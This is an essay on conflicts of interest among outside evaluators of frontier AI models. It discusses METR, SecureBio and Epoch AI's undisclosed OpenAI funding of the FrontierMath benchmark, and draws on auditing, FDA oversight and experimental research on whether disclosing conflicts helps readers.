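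One METR report, quoted by NPR, discloses that some people directly involved in the evaluation "have close personal relationships with AI company staff". Readers therefore know that people who did the work had these ties, but not how many people or which companies. METR has since introduced a conflict of interest policy under which it weighs a person's skills against their potential bias. Some compromise of this kind is hard to avoid. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with enough expertise will probably have crossed paths during their careers.

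### What SecureBio disclosed about GPT-6 Astra

SecureBio's disclosure for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows why AEF-1 covers working conditions as well as money. SecureBio recorded four business days of testing instead of the agreed five. As NPR reported, it also disclosed that it had reduced the scope of its assessment, and it compared its figures with the 20 business days that AEF-1 says are often necessary.

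A statement about funding alone would not have revealed this shortage of time. SecureBio also gave modest evidence of its independence by publishing the numbers, which reflect badly on a company it may want to work with again.

Short timetables like this one are common. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its public release. If more evaluators published how much time they requested and how much they received, readers could see whether one developer consistently granted less of the requested time than the others.

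According to Zvi, Apollo Research has also agreed that its two reports on OpenAI will list the questions Apollo could not assess. Mother Jones reported that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. That admission is useful because readers of the assessment might otherwise assume that METR had chosen the scope.

According to Reuters, OpenAI said in September 2026 that developers and assessors should agree on scope and access before testing and should disclose their methods and conflicts. But it didn't commit to any particular level of detail in that statement, so a disclosure could be one sentence or ten pages long.

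### The open letter of September 2026

On 18 September 2026, the day Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture, AI researchers published a letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". AFP reported that day that the letter had more than 100 signatories, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

The letter set three minimum conditions. Frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator. The evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with them, and it should not accept "any form of payment or other reward" that depends on its findings.

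These conditions require more than disclosure, because an evaluator that fails one can't fix the problem by disclosing it. They still allow a developer to pay for an evaluation, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.

The word "significant" could refer to the size of a contract or to its share of the evaluator's income. A $2 million consulting contract would be trivial to a global firm but could keep a small non-profit running. The ban on ownership covers a developer that owns an evaluator, but not an evaluator whose staff own shares in the developer. It is also unclear whether free computing for unrelated research counts as commercial business.

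The phrase "other reward" may cover access. If a company gave an evaluator wider access only because its first report was favourable, the access would be a reward for the finding. But the company could always say it was rewarding good work, and an outsider would struggle to prove otherwise. The three conditions also don't settle who should decide whether an evaluator meets them. Unless someone is given that role, each company can decide for itself whether the evaluator it wants to hire qualifies.

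### A thin disclosure and a full one

Suppose Larkfield, a small non-profit, has tested a developer's new model. It could end its report with the sentence "We received funding from the developer." This is true and would satisfy a rule that only required Larkfield to disclose its funding. A fuller statement might read as follows.

> The developer asked us to test whether its model could help an untrained person break into a company's network. It paid us $600,000 before testing began, and the payment did not depend on our findings. It also gave us $250,000 worth of computing, which we used for other research. Together, these made up 20% of our support this year. We are discussing a second contract with the developer. One of the five people on our team worked for the developer until March and still owns shares in it. She explained how its monitoring system works but did not choose the tests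 or score the results. A researcher with no ties to the developer rescored 200 of our 1,000 transcripts without seeing the original scores, and 192 of the scores matched. We asked for 20 business days and received 12, so we tested the model only in English. The developer read our draft and asked us to remove four passages. We removed three that described its security systems and kept one that described a failed safeguard. The removals do not change our conclusions. An outside adviser reviewed our ties to the developer before we began, and we will update this statement if those ties change within a year.

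The share of income is more informative than the amount. Larkfield received $4 million in cash this year, so the fee was 15% of its cash income. Counting the free computing, the developer contributed $850,000 of Larkfield's $4.25 million total, or 20%. Larkfield could survive losing that money, but it would probably have to cut staff. The same $850,000 would hardly matter to a large consultancy. Koivula and Tlaie list dependence on a single client as a separate threat to independence, and readers can't assess that risk without knowing the share.

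The first sentence of the statement also matters, because a company can influence an evaluation by choosing a convenient question. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's innovation department (ISED), recommends stating an evaluation's purpose. Readers can then judge whether the evaluator chose suitable tests. Here, they can see that Larkfield examined hacking by beginners, and that its report contains little about what an expert could do with the model.

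The details about the former employee let a reader check whether Larkfield dealt with her conflict sensibly. She had useful knowledge, and Larkfield used it without letting her choose the tests or judge the model's performance. The second researcher disagreed with only 4% of the scores checked, which suggests that the scoring was fairly consistent. This doesn't show that the tests were well chosen, because both researchers scored answers to the same tests.

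Larkfield has done less about the second contract. Everyone on the team, including the researcher with no personal ties, may want the developer to sign it. Larkfield could reduce the problem by postponing negotiations until it had published the report. If it didn't, readers would at least know to look more carefully at close calls that favored the developer.

The statement doesn't give the former employee's name or the value of her shares. The adviser should know both, since a $5,000 holding and a $5 million holding call for different responses, but the public can judge the safeguards without either. The FDA's system similarly has companies send investigators' details to the agency but doesn't itself require companies to publish them.

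An evaluator with no ties could write a much shorter statement: "Neither Larkfield nor anyone on the team received money, free computing or other benefits from the developer, owns shares in it, has worked for it, or has a close personal relationship with its staff." Because this statement names each kind of tie, Larkfield couldn't excuse a false claim by saying that nobody had asked about it.

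## Why conflicts are missed or withheld

Someone who checks AI models may fail to disclose a conflict of interest for any of five reasons. She may not see the conflict, or nobody may ask about it. A contract may forbid her to mention it, or she may lose access or income if she does. And if nobody checks what she declares, she can leave something out, on purpose or by accident, without anyone noticing. No published study appears to have measured how often AI auditors and evaluators fail to disclose a conflict, so the evidence comes from a few AI cases and from older professions.

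### OpenAI's money and the FrontierMath benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems for comparing AI models. In November 2024 Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies AI progress, announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. More than 60 mathematicians helped write the problems, which Epoch kept unpublished so that models could not learn the answers during training. According to Fortune (2025), models such as OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini solved less than 2% of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced a new model, o3, that had solved just over 25%.

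Few people outside OpenAI and Epoch knew that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. The first four versions of Epoch's paper did not acknowledge OpenAI's support. The fifth, posted about seven hours before the o3 announcement, thanked OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark", which readers could have taken to mean advice or free use of a model. Epoch did not explain then that OpenAI owned the problems and could read most of the solutions.

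In January 2025 an Epoch contractor with the username Meemi drew attention to the connection in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. To keep the problems from leaking, Epoch had contributors sign non-disclosure agreements and told them not to email about the problems or write them up in online editors. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that these agreements covered only the problems themselves. According to Meemi, most contributors believed that only Epoch would use their work.

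Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, replied that Epoch had told some of the mathematicians that an AI lab was paying, but not systematically and without naming the lab. The mathematician Carina Hong claimed that six major contributors did not know OpenAI would have exclusive access, according to TechCrunch's *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (2025).

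Days later, Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* gave a fuller account. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had the questions and solutions to most of them, but would receive only the questions for a "holdout" set of 50. Epoch could test any company's models on the benchmark and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems. OpenAI's competitors therefore could not study them as OpenAI could.

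The holdout set was meant to let Epoch test OpenAI's models on problems whose solutions OpenAI had never seen, but Epoch was still finishing it, so nobody outside OpenAI had yet confirmed o3's score this way. Epoch's lead mathematician wrote on Reddit that he personally believed the score, but that Epoch could not vouch for it before running its own test.

Besiroglu said that OpenAI had made only a verbal agreement not to train its models on the problems. Several forum readers thought that even a written promise would leave a gap, because OpenAI could run experimental models on the benchmark and keep whichever changes raised the score, without training on the problems. An OpenAI researcher, Nat McAleese, denied that the company had used FrontierMath at all to guide the development of o3. One commenter found this plausible because Epoch had started creating the problems only around September,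 which left OpenAI little time to use them.

Besiroglu apologised and said that Epoch should have refused to do the work unless it could be open with its contributors. Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both to the public.

Epoch's later reports contain much more detail. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* states that OpenAI had all 290 problems in the benchmark's three easier tiers and the solutions to 237 of them. OpenAI also had 28 of the 48 problems in the hardest tier, with solutions. The report gives separate scores for the problems whose solutions Epoch had held back. On the easier tiers, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems OpenAI had solutions to and 42% of the others. On the hardest tier, it solved 55% of the problems OpenAI did not have and 25% of the rest.

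Neither difference was statistically significant, and only 20 of the hardest problems were hidden from OpenAI, so the comparison could miss a modest advantage. It is still far more useful than a sentence about funding, because readers can use it to look for signs that OpenAI's access inflated its scores. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* now carries a standing notice about OpenAI's funding and access that refers to a conflict of interest statement.

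### Not seeing the conflict

Epoch's leaders knew about their tie to OpenAI, but people often fail to notice that a tie is affecting their judgement. The clearest evidence comes from financial auditing. In an experiment reported in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (2010), Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman gave 139 professional auditors five invented cases that accounting rules did not clearly settle. They told half of the auditors that the company had hired them, and the other half that they were working for an outside investor considering putting money into it.

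Auditors working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor. If the choice of client made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time (p = 0.037). Both groups had read the same cases, and no real client could reward or punish them.

The difference was modest and came from one experiment. An investor may also prefer an auditor who is too cautious, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from leniency towards the company. The auditors may also have been unusually wary. Their consent form mentioned "Auditor independence and bias", and they had all recently left Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice. Even so, the client's identity seems to have influenced them.

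In a second experiment, Moore and colleagues recruited 112 people through newspaper advertisements and campus flyers. Participants played the buyer or seller of a fictional company, or an agent advising one of them. After advising their clients, the agents privately estimated the company's true value and could earn a bonus for coming close to an expert panel's valuation, which was $14 million. The sellers' agents estimated $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents $9.8 million.

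The agents realised that their roles had influenced them, but not by how much. On average, sellers' agents thought their role had raised their estimate by $0.89 million, and buyers' agents thought theirs had lowered it by $0.13 million. These amounts add up to about $1 million of a gap of nearly $8 million. In a third experiment, 57% of agents bet that their estimate was within $1.5 million of the experts' figure, but only 25% were right.

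How the agents were paid made no significant difference to their private estimates. Some received a flat fee, some earned more if their client got a better price, and others hoped their client would reward them with future business. But only 56 agents were divided among the three schemes, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. The result still suggests that a flat fee is not enough to make someone impartial, which matters for AI companies that promise not to tie an evaluator's payment to the findings.

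These experiments measured judgement rather than disclosure, but they suggest how to word disclosure forms. An evaluator asked whether any tie has affected her work may honestly answer no and be wrong. She can answer more reliably if the form asks whether she owns shares in the developer.

Bias can also build up over several years. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) calls this "moral seduction". It describes an auditor who lets a client keep an accounting practice at the edge of what the rules allow. The next year the client goes slightly further, and the auditor accepts it because objecting would cast doubt on his earlier decision. In the third year he approves a clear violation, hoping the client will soon correct it. By the fourth year, he and the client are hiding what they have done.

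Moore and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis about how Arthur Andersen came to approve the accounts of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Their paper is theoretical, so it does not show how often auditors behave this way. As an example of professional confidence, they cite Gary Shamis, who chaired a committee of the American accountants' professional body. In 2000 he told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that accountants "would never be influenced by our own personal financial well being".

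Disclosure could fail gradually. Suppose Larkfield, a small non-profit that tests AI models, receives $2,000 of free computing from a developer and doesn't mention it because the amount is trivial. The next year it receives $30,000, and the report's author copies the previous year's disclosure statement. By the third year the support is worth $250,000. Larkfield would have to disclose it and explain why the earlier reports left it out, which gives its staff a new reason not to disclose it.

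The accounting scholar Mark Nelson objected to the broader argument because he thought people should trust the profession and gather more data before reforming it. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006), in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated*, replied that inaction was riskier than reform and that the industry had used arguments like Nelson's to protect its income. Nelson had a point about the data, since researchers disagreed about whether consulting fees had biased real audits. His caution is a better argument against banning ties than against disclosing them, because a ban can cost an auditor much of its business, while a list of ties is usually cheap to produce. Disclosure can still have side effects.

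### Questions that leave ties out

Suppose the only question on a disclosure form is "Did the developer pay you for this evaluation?" An evaluator who gets free computing from the developer, shares a flat with one of its engineers and has applied for a job there can truthfully answer no. She may even believe she has disclosed everything relevant, assuming that the form's author knew what mattered.

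A broader question can cover more conflicts, but it relies on evaluators to recognise them, and their judgement is least reliable about their own conflicts. ISED, Canada's innovation department, proposes in its guidance that AI evaluators signal "any potential conflicts of interest". That wording could cover free computing, friendships and future jobs, but only if the evaluator recognises them as conflicts.

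People may also disclose no more than the rules require. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations are more likely to do the minimum when they carry out an assessment only to satisfy the law. If the same is true of disclosure, an evaluator will probably omit free computing it has received unless the form lists it.

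Regulators sometimes stop requiring disclosure. Moore and colleagues describe how in 1978 the SEC began requiring companies to disclose consulting and other non-audit services from their auditors once the fees reached 3% of the audit fee. It dropped the rule in 1982 because it thought investors had little use for the information. By 1999 non-audit services made up 66% of the major accounting firms' revenue. The SEC tried to ban many of these services in 2000, but after heavy lobbying it settled for requiring companies to disclose the fees. There is no reason to think the lack of a rule caused the growth, but for most of two decades investors had no guaranteed way to find out how much consulting work a company was giving its auditor.

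This cause partly explains Epoch's case. In 2024 evaluators had no widely adopted standard like AEF-1 to prompt them to disclose conflicts, and many contributors had no reason to suspect that a non-profit's benchmark belonged to an AI company. But Epoch already knew about the tie and, before announcing the benchmark, had asked OpenAI for permission to disclose it.

### Contracts that require silence

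Epoch's contract barred it from publicly disclosing OpenAI's involvement without the company's consent, which OpenAI did not give until shortly before it announced o3. Epoch therefore could not have named its funder in November without breaking the agreement.

Besiroglu went further in his first explanation, writing that the contract had "specifically prevented" Epoch from disclosing the source of the funding and OpenAI's access to the data. Epoch AI later acknowledged that the contract had not stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. Both accounts can be true if the contract barred Epoch only from disclosing OpenAI's name and the details of the deal. In that case, the contract explains why Epoch didn't tell the public about OpenAI, but not why it didn't tell many of the mathematicians that an AI company was involved.

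Companies can have good reasons for wanting confidentiality. Rivals might learn from an evaluator's client list that a company is about to release a model or is working on a new ability. But a company can usually protect this information without hiding the conflict. Epoch could have written, "An AI company paid for this benchmark and can see most of the answers. We will name it when our agreement allows." Readers would then have known to be careful when any AI company announced an unusually good score on it.

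One commenter on *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* suggested that outsiders ask Epoch whether it had any undisclosed funders, and that Epoch commit to answering "yes", "no" or "can't reply", to expose secret funding agreements. An evaluator bound by a confidentiality clause could answer "can't reply" without naming anyone, and readers could draw their own conclusions. This would work only if evaluators avoided clauses that also forbade them to reveal that the agreement existed.

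The evaluator also shares responsibility for a contract it chose to sign. Besiroglu accepted this when he said Epoch should have negotiated harder. A small organisation may have little bargaining power, but it can at least read the confidentiality clause before recruiting contributors. Non-disparagement terms, which stop people from criticising a company, can similarly silence individual employees.

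### What disclosure can cost

An evaluator who is free to disclose a conflict may still decide that it has too much to lose by doing so. California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan has heard evaluators say they must be careful if they want companies to let them back in. She told Jefferson Public Radio that this made her wonder what they were "avoiding saying" to keep their access and contracts.

Her account is second-hand, and she did not name the evaluators. They also seem to have been talking more about their findings than their ties. But the same fear could discourage disclosures that make a company look bad, such as that it had cut the testing time or had asked the evaluator to keep its funding secret. Some evaluators take the risk, as SecureBio did when it published how little time OpenAI had given it.

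Financial auditors have faced this problem for decades. Moore and colleagues cite research which found that companies were more likely to change auditors after a critical report. They also point out that honesty can bring an immediate and certain loss, while the penalty for keeping quiet may never come. Many people would rather risk the penalty than accept the loss. An evaluator might keep quiet to avoid losing a contract today, even if she knows that exposure would ruin her reputation.

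The danger grows if companies can choose among many evaluators. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares AI audits to the bond-rating business before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers of bonds could shop around for the rating they wanted. An AI company could avoid evaluators who publish awkward details about their working conditions, and other evaluators would soon notice and might withhold such details to get work.

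Disclosure would probably have caused problems for Epoch too. Some mathematicians might have declined to take part if they had known that an AI company was paying, particularly those who hoped the benchmark would give early warning of dangerous progress. Others might have wanted more money. The contractor who exposed the tie noted that many people will work for less at a charitably funded non-profit than on a project for OpenAI. Epoch also had a continuing relationship to protect, since OpenAI went on to commission a set of even harder problems. There is no direct evidence that any of these considerations influenced Epoch's decisions.

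### When nobody checks

A disclosure rule does little if officials accept incomplete forms. The FDA's rule on clinical investigators' financial interests is an example. *The Food and Drug Administration's Oversight of Clinical Investigators' Financial Information* (2009), a report by the HHS Office of Inspector General, the US health department's watchdog, examined how well the rule worked. The office reviewed all 118 marketing applications the FDA approved for new drugs, biological products and medical devices in the 2007 financial year.

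The applications listed 29,691 investigators, of whom 206, or about 1%, declared a financial interest. The inspector general contrasted this with research finding that 23% to 28% of academic researchers had financial interests in medical companies.

The contrast does not show that thousands of investigators hid their interests. Investigators did not have to report payments or shares in a listed company that fell below the FDA's dollar thresholds, and they had to report ties only to the company behind the trial, not to the whole medical industry. Many were practising doctors, who may have had fewer such ties than academics.

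The missing paperwork is stronger evidence of a problem. Of the 118 approved applications, 42% lacked complete financial information. In 28%, the company said it had tried and failed to get details from at least one investigator. The rules allowed this, but it left the FDA with no financial information on 1,123 people, more than five times the number who had declared an interest. In 23%, the company had left out a required form or attachment. Some applications had both problems. The FDA approved 7% of applications with no financial forms at all, although it could have refused to accept them.

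A company could also have left an investigator off the forms. The FDA would have struggled to notice, because it could produce a full list of investigators for only 7% of the applications. Its inspectors did not routinely look at financial records when they visited trial sites.

Inspectors sometimes found undisclosed ties when they looked. In 2006, FDA reviewers requested an inspection because they were worried about financial interests in one case. The inspectors found that one investigator had not told the company about his interests, and that the company had not told the FDA about those of five others. The FDA sent the company a letter suggesting improvements. The case shows that an inspection can uncover ties that a review of the paperwork would miss, but not how common such failures were, because it had already aroused suspicion.

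For 31% of the applications, FDA staff left no written record of reviewing the information they received. The FDA's drug centre, whose reviewers used a template with a question about financial interests, recorded a review for 95% of its applications. The centre for biological products, which had only a draft template, recorded one for 23%, and the centre for devices, which had no template, did so for 28%. The centres may have differed in other ways, but a standard question probably helped.

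Of the 118 applications, 49 included at least one declared interest. In 10 of those 49, neither the company nor the FDA recorded any action in response.

The HHS Office of Inspector General recommended that companies send the FDA their investigators' financial details before a trial begins, while there is still time to change who runs it. The FDA objected that this would take too much extra work. The office still lists the recommendation as unimplemented on its website.

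AI evaluators have even less oversight. The FDA held files that the inspector general could count, and medicine has public databases of company payments that outsiders can compare with doctors' declarations. AI evaluators mostly send their declarations to the developer or publish them in their own reports, so a researcher would struggle to find out how many evaluations took place, let alone how many lacked a declaration.

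Nobody had the job of checking Epoch's disclosures. The public learned the details because a contractor noticed a change in a paper's acknowledgements and chose to write about it. The post was not fully reliable, which is a weakness of depending on volunteers. The contractor wrongly guessed that Epoch had thanked OpenAI only after the o3 announcement, and repeated a second-hand claim that OpenAI used the problems to validate its models. The contractor later wrote that spreading this claim had been wrong and misleading if McAleese's denial was true.

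### Innocent explanations for Epoch's silence

The contract best explains why the public did not learn about OpenAI's role in November 2024. Staying silent was easier because there were no clear norms and nobody was there to check. The drawbacks of disclosure may have mattered, but nobody has shown that they did. Failure to notice the conflict is the weakest explanation, although Epoch's leaders may have underestimated how much the tie to OpenAI would matter to the mathematicians.

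There is also a fairly innocent explanation. Few organisations can afford to commission hundreds of research-level mathematics problems, and Epoch had approached several possible funders before it reached a deal with OpenAI. One forum commenter suggested that the staff who recruited mathematicians may not have attended the meetings with OpenAI or thought about what the agreement meant for contributors. In an organisation of about 20 people, each person could easily have assumed that someone else had explained the funding. Epoch did tell some contributors that a lab was paying, which suggests it had not planned to deceive them all.

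The economist Paul Romer takes a much harsher view in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, where he focuses on Epoch's changing statements about the holdout set and concludes that "muddle is the way to obfuscate". Besiroglu's reply had given the impression that the set already existed, but Epoch's lead mathematician said that his team was still developing it. Epoch then disclosed that OpenAI would own those problems too and would see the questions in advance.

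Romer is right that the confusion favoured OpenAI and Epoch, because a finished holdout set would have made o3's score more believable. But organisations often contradict themselves when several people answer critics at once, and Epoch itself published the less flattering version within days. The innocent explanation is more convincing for these muddled statements than for the original failure to inform contributors. Epoch gave the mathematicians detailed instructions about email and online editors, and could have added a sentence saying that an AI company was paying for their work.

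## What disclosure does to the discloser and the reader

People usually defend disclosure on the ground that a warned reader can protect herself. The current guidance on reporting medical trials, *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, justifies it this way: authors' conflicts give readers context for judging how rigorous a trial was and how likely it is to be biased. The argument rests on four premises:

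1. Readers notice the disclosure.
2. They understand how the tie could have affected the work.
3. They discount the findings by about the right amount.
4. The person who discloses a tie behaves no worse for having done so.

Researchers have tested these premises on students, passers-by, doctors and journal reviewers, but not on AI evaluators. A small group of colleagues, chiefly Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein, Don Moore and Sunita Sah, ran most of the experiments.

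### Coin jars and house prices

The best-known experiment is in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005). Students acting as advisers examined six jars of coins closely and suggested what each was worth. Other students, the estimators, saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and then made their own guess. Estimators earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate, while others earned more when the estimator guessed too high. Among estimators whose advisers gained from high guesses, some saw a note in large bold type explaining how the adviser was paid, and the rest did not.

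Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives the full results for the 147 students. Advisers privately recorded their own estimate of each jar, with a bonus for accuracy, so the researchers could measure how much they exaggerated. Advisers suggested $3.32 more than they privately believed when the conflict was secret, and $7.10 more when the estimator knew about it. The warned estimators discounted the advice more heavily, by about $2.50, but the advice had risen by $4.

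One flaw in this experiment was that the students tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to their true value. The warned estimators' guesses averaged $18.14, close to the jars' true average of $18.16, even though their individual guesses were further off than anyone else's.

A second experiment, with 261 people, avoided this problem by using four Pittsburgh houses that had sold for between $175,000 and just over $200,000. Only the advisers saw tax valuations and recent prices of similar homes. Each pair worked for four rounds, and advisers with a conflict to disclose had to write it out by hand. Estimators told of the conflict took about $14,000 more off the advice than those who weren't told, but the advisers who disclosed had raised it by about $19,000.

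| Average result | No conflict | Conflict kept secret | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin jars: advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Coin jars: estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Coin jars: size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Coin jars: estimator's earnings per jar | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Houses: advice | $204,331 | $236,138 | $255,394 |
| Houses: estimator's guess | $202,529 | $221,209 | $229,605 |
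| Houses: estimator's earnings per house | $1.86 | $1.37 | $0.87 |

Disclosure did not significantly raise the average guess in either experiment. It hurt the house-price estimators by making their guesses slightly higher and more scattered, since some people discounted far too little and others too much.

The advice probably got worse for two reasons. An adviser who expects her listener to discount what she says may exaggerate to compensate. She may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned about her conflict of interest, an effect psychologists call moral licensing. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore examined both mechanisms in later studies, reported in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011).

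The basic result has held up in at least one repetition. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) had 97 advisers help strangers guess how many dots in a grid were filled. Advisers who had to disclose their conflict suggested 92 dots too many on average, compared with 29 for those who kept it secret. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy used coin jars and concluded that mandatory disclosure can make the problem worse, and may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. Their work is useful because they don't belong to the original research group.

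### Why readers discount too little

Even an obviously unreliable number pulls people's judgement towards it, an effect known as anchoring. Cain and Moore gave 112 students figures that were 50% too high or too low, such as a US population of 422 million when the true figure was 281 million. They warned one group that the figure came from someone who wanted a high answer, and another that it came from someone who wanted a low one. A third group read a vague warning modelled on stockbrokers' boilerplate, and a fourth learned that the figure was random. Students who saw high figures gave higher answers, and the choice of warning made no significant difference.

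An adviser with a conflict of interest can be biased without knowing it. Many people think of such a conflict as a temptation to lie, so they may stop worrying once they decide that the adviser is honest. Disclosure can even make an adviser seem more credible. A patient whose doctor discloses research funding from a drug company may conclude that the doctor is unusually open, or an expert on the drug.

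### Pressure to follow advice one distrusts

A disclosure can also make it awkward to say no to an adviser. In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain split 240 people in Pittsburgh into advisers and choosers. Each chooser could roll one of two dice for prizes, and 98% of people in a separate test preferred the prizes on die A. Advisers with a conflict would get their own roll only if the chooser picked die B. The chooser read the full list of prizes and then decided while the adviser watched.

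The share of choosers who took the worse die was 42% when advisers kept the conflict to themselves and 76% when they disclosed it. Among choosers whose adviser recommended die B, those who had read the disclosure trusted the advice less but felt more uncomfortable about rejecting it and more obliged to help. They had taken "I earn something if you choose B" as a request. In a second experiment, with 62 pairs and a top prize of $50 instead of $20, the share taking the worse die rose from 30% without disclosure to 75% with it.

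The advice itself did not get significantly worse in either experiment, so moral licensing is less reliable than the coin-jar results suggest. The pressure depended on who made the disclosure. In a third experiment, 75% of choosers took the worse die when the adviser told them about the conflict, but only 53% did when they read about it in their instructions without the adviser knowing. Sah and colleagues also found less pressure when people could decide in private or change their minds later.

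### Expert readers who changed nothing

Students guessing the value of coins may not respond to disclosure the way professionals do when reading a report in their own field. In *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review*, John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2019) studied 838 experts who reviewed papers for the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. Between 2014 and 2018, the journal sent 1,480 manuscripts to reviewers who did not know the authors' names. It gave a random half of the reviewers the authors' full declarations of interest.

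The declarations had no detectable effect. Reviewers who saw them rated manuscripts 2.74 out of 5 on average, and those who did not gave 2.70. For manuscripts whose authors had declared a conflict, the averages were 2.96 and 2.85, so if anything, reviewers who saw the declarations rated them slightly higher. The trial was large enough to detect a difference of 0.4 points, the smallest that the journal's editors had said would change their decision.

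Inattention doesn't explain this well, since 78% of the informed reviewers who answered a later survey remembered the declaration. They also believed they could correct for a conflict once they knew about it, but 81% of those asked whether it had affected their written review answered "not at all".

Some of the reviewers may have been right to leave their scores alone. The journal's form counted government and university grants as conflicts, and few people would mark down a paper because of a government grant. Only 22% of the manuscripts with a declared conflict reported money from a company. Even for those papers, the two groups gave nearly identical scores (2.88 and 2.85), although there were too few such papers to rule out a modest effect.

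The reviewers also had no instructions. John and colleagues point out that there is no consensus on whether a reviewer who learns of a serious conflict should recommend rejection, scrutinise the methods or consult another expert. They suggest that editors could assign an extra reviewer to such papers. They also note that disclosure may help in ways their trial did not measure, such as by letting watchdogs study how funding relates to results.

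Doctors reading for their own education responded similarly. In *Effect of Different Financial Competing Interest Statements on Readers' Perceptions*, Schroter, Pakpoor and colleagues gave 749 British doctors an article on gout or indigestion with one of four statements about the author's interests. The statements made no significant difference to the doctors' confidence in the conclusions. Fewer than one in ten invited doctors volunteered. The researchers also could not tell whether participants thought the ties unimportant or had skipped the statement.

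### When people can refuse the conflict

The advisers in the coin-jar and house-price experiments could not give up their conflict. In practice people often can, for example by selling shares or turning down a consulting job. Sah and Loewenstein therefore repeated their dot experiment with 101 pairs and let advisers choose between earning $5 if the other person's estimate was accurate and $10 if it was at least 100 dots too high.

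Sixty-three percent of advisers chose a conflict of interest when nobody would find out, compared with 33% when they had to disclose their choice. With disclosure, the people they advised were right 35% of the time and earned $1.73 on average, compared with 14% and $0.71 without it. Refusing the conflict cost advisers money on average, and most of those who refused gave an ethical reason.

A third experiment, with 248 pairs, added voluntary disclosure. Without disclosure, 39% of advisers accepted the conflict, compared with 16% under mandatory disclosure and 24% when advisers could choose whether to disclose. Given that choice, every adviser who refused the conflict disclosed the refusal, and 55% of those who accepted it disclosed the conflict. Voluntary disclosure may have worked this well only because the researchers told people when their adviser had chosen not to disclose. In ordinary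 life, readers often overlook a missing disclosure.

Having to disclose the conflict did not make advisers who accepted it in the third experiment more honest. Their advice was roughly 140 dots too high under all three sets of rules. People receiving advice did better on average with disclosure because fewer advisers accepted the conflict.

Sah and Loewenstein also cite evidence from outside the laboratory. After the District of Columbia made drug companies disclose their marketing costs, their marketing spending there, including gifts to doctors, tended to fall between 2007 and 2010. This fits the experiments but is weaker evidence, because the financial crisis happened during the same years and nobody can tell whether doctors refused gifts or companies stopped offering them.

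In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) question other researchers' laboratory results suggesting that feedback, sanctions and professional norms offset the harm. They argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Cain has some stake in this dispute, since he helped run the coin-jar study. Their objection has less force against the experiments in which advisers could refuse the conflict, because disclosure in those experiments did not have to help anyone spot a lie.

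### What could carry over to AI

The finding about avoidable conflicts is the most promising for AI evaluators, but it applies only to ties they can give up. An evaluator who has to publish her shareholdings may decide to sell them, and a non-profit may turn down free computing power for unrelated research. But neither can test an unreleased model without the developer's permission, and an in-house tester has to be an employee. For those ties, the coin-jar experiment is the closer comparison, and disclosure might do nothing or make matters worse.

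Whether disclosure leads people to refuse a conflict also depends on what they would lose by refusing. Advisers in the dot experiments gave up a few dollars. Accenture would have to give up its joint business group with Anthropic, and it is unlikely to do that just to avoid a line in a report. Some people will also keep the conflict and find a way around the disclosure rule. Cain warns that a duty to disclose can lead advisers to sidestep the technical conditions that trigger it, even when doing so leaves them somewhat worse off.

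It is less clear whether disclosure would make AI evaluators exaggerate. The advisers in the experiments were mostly anonymous and profited directly from misleading answers. Evaluators put their organisation's name on reports that others may later prove wrong, and many refuse payment that depends on the result. Moral licensing could still affect close calls. A team that has disclosed that it received free computing may feel it has dealt with the conflict of interest, and take less care when deciding whether to call a worrying result "inconclusive".

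A member of the public would struggle to use a one-line disclosure in a system card. Suppose the card says that an outside firm rated the model's cybersecurity risk as low, and that the developer paid the firm. An estimator could subtract $5 from the suggested value of a jar, but the reader has no obvious way to adjust a rating of "low". She may ignore the payment or dismiss the whole assessment, and either could be a mistake. She is unlikely to feel pressure to help the firm, because she will never meet anyone who works there.

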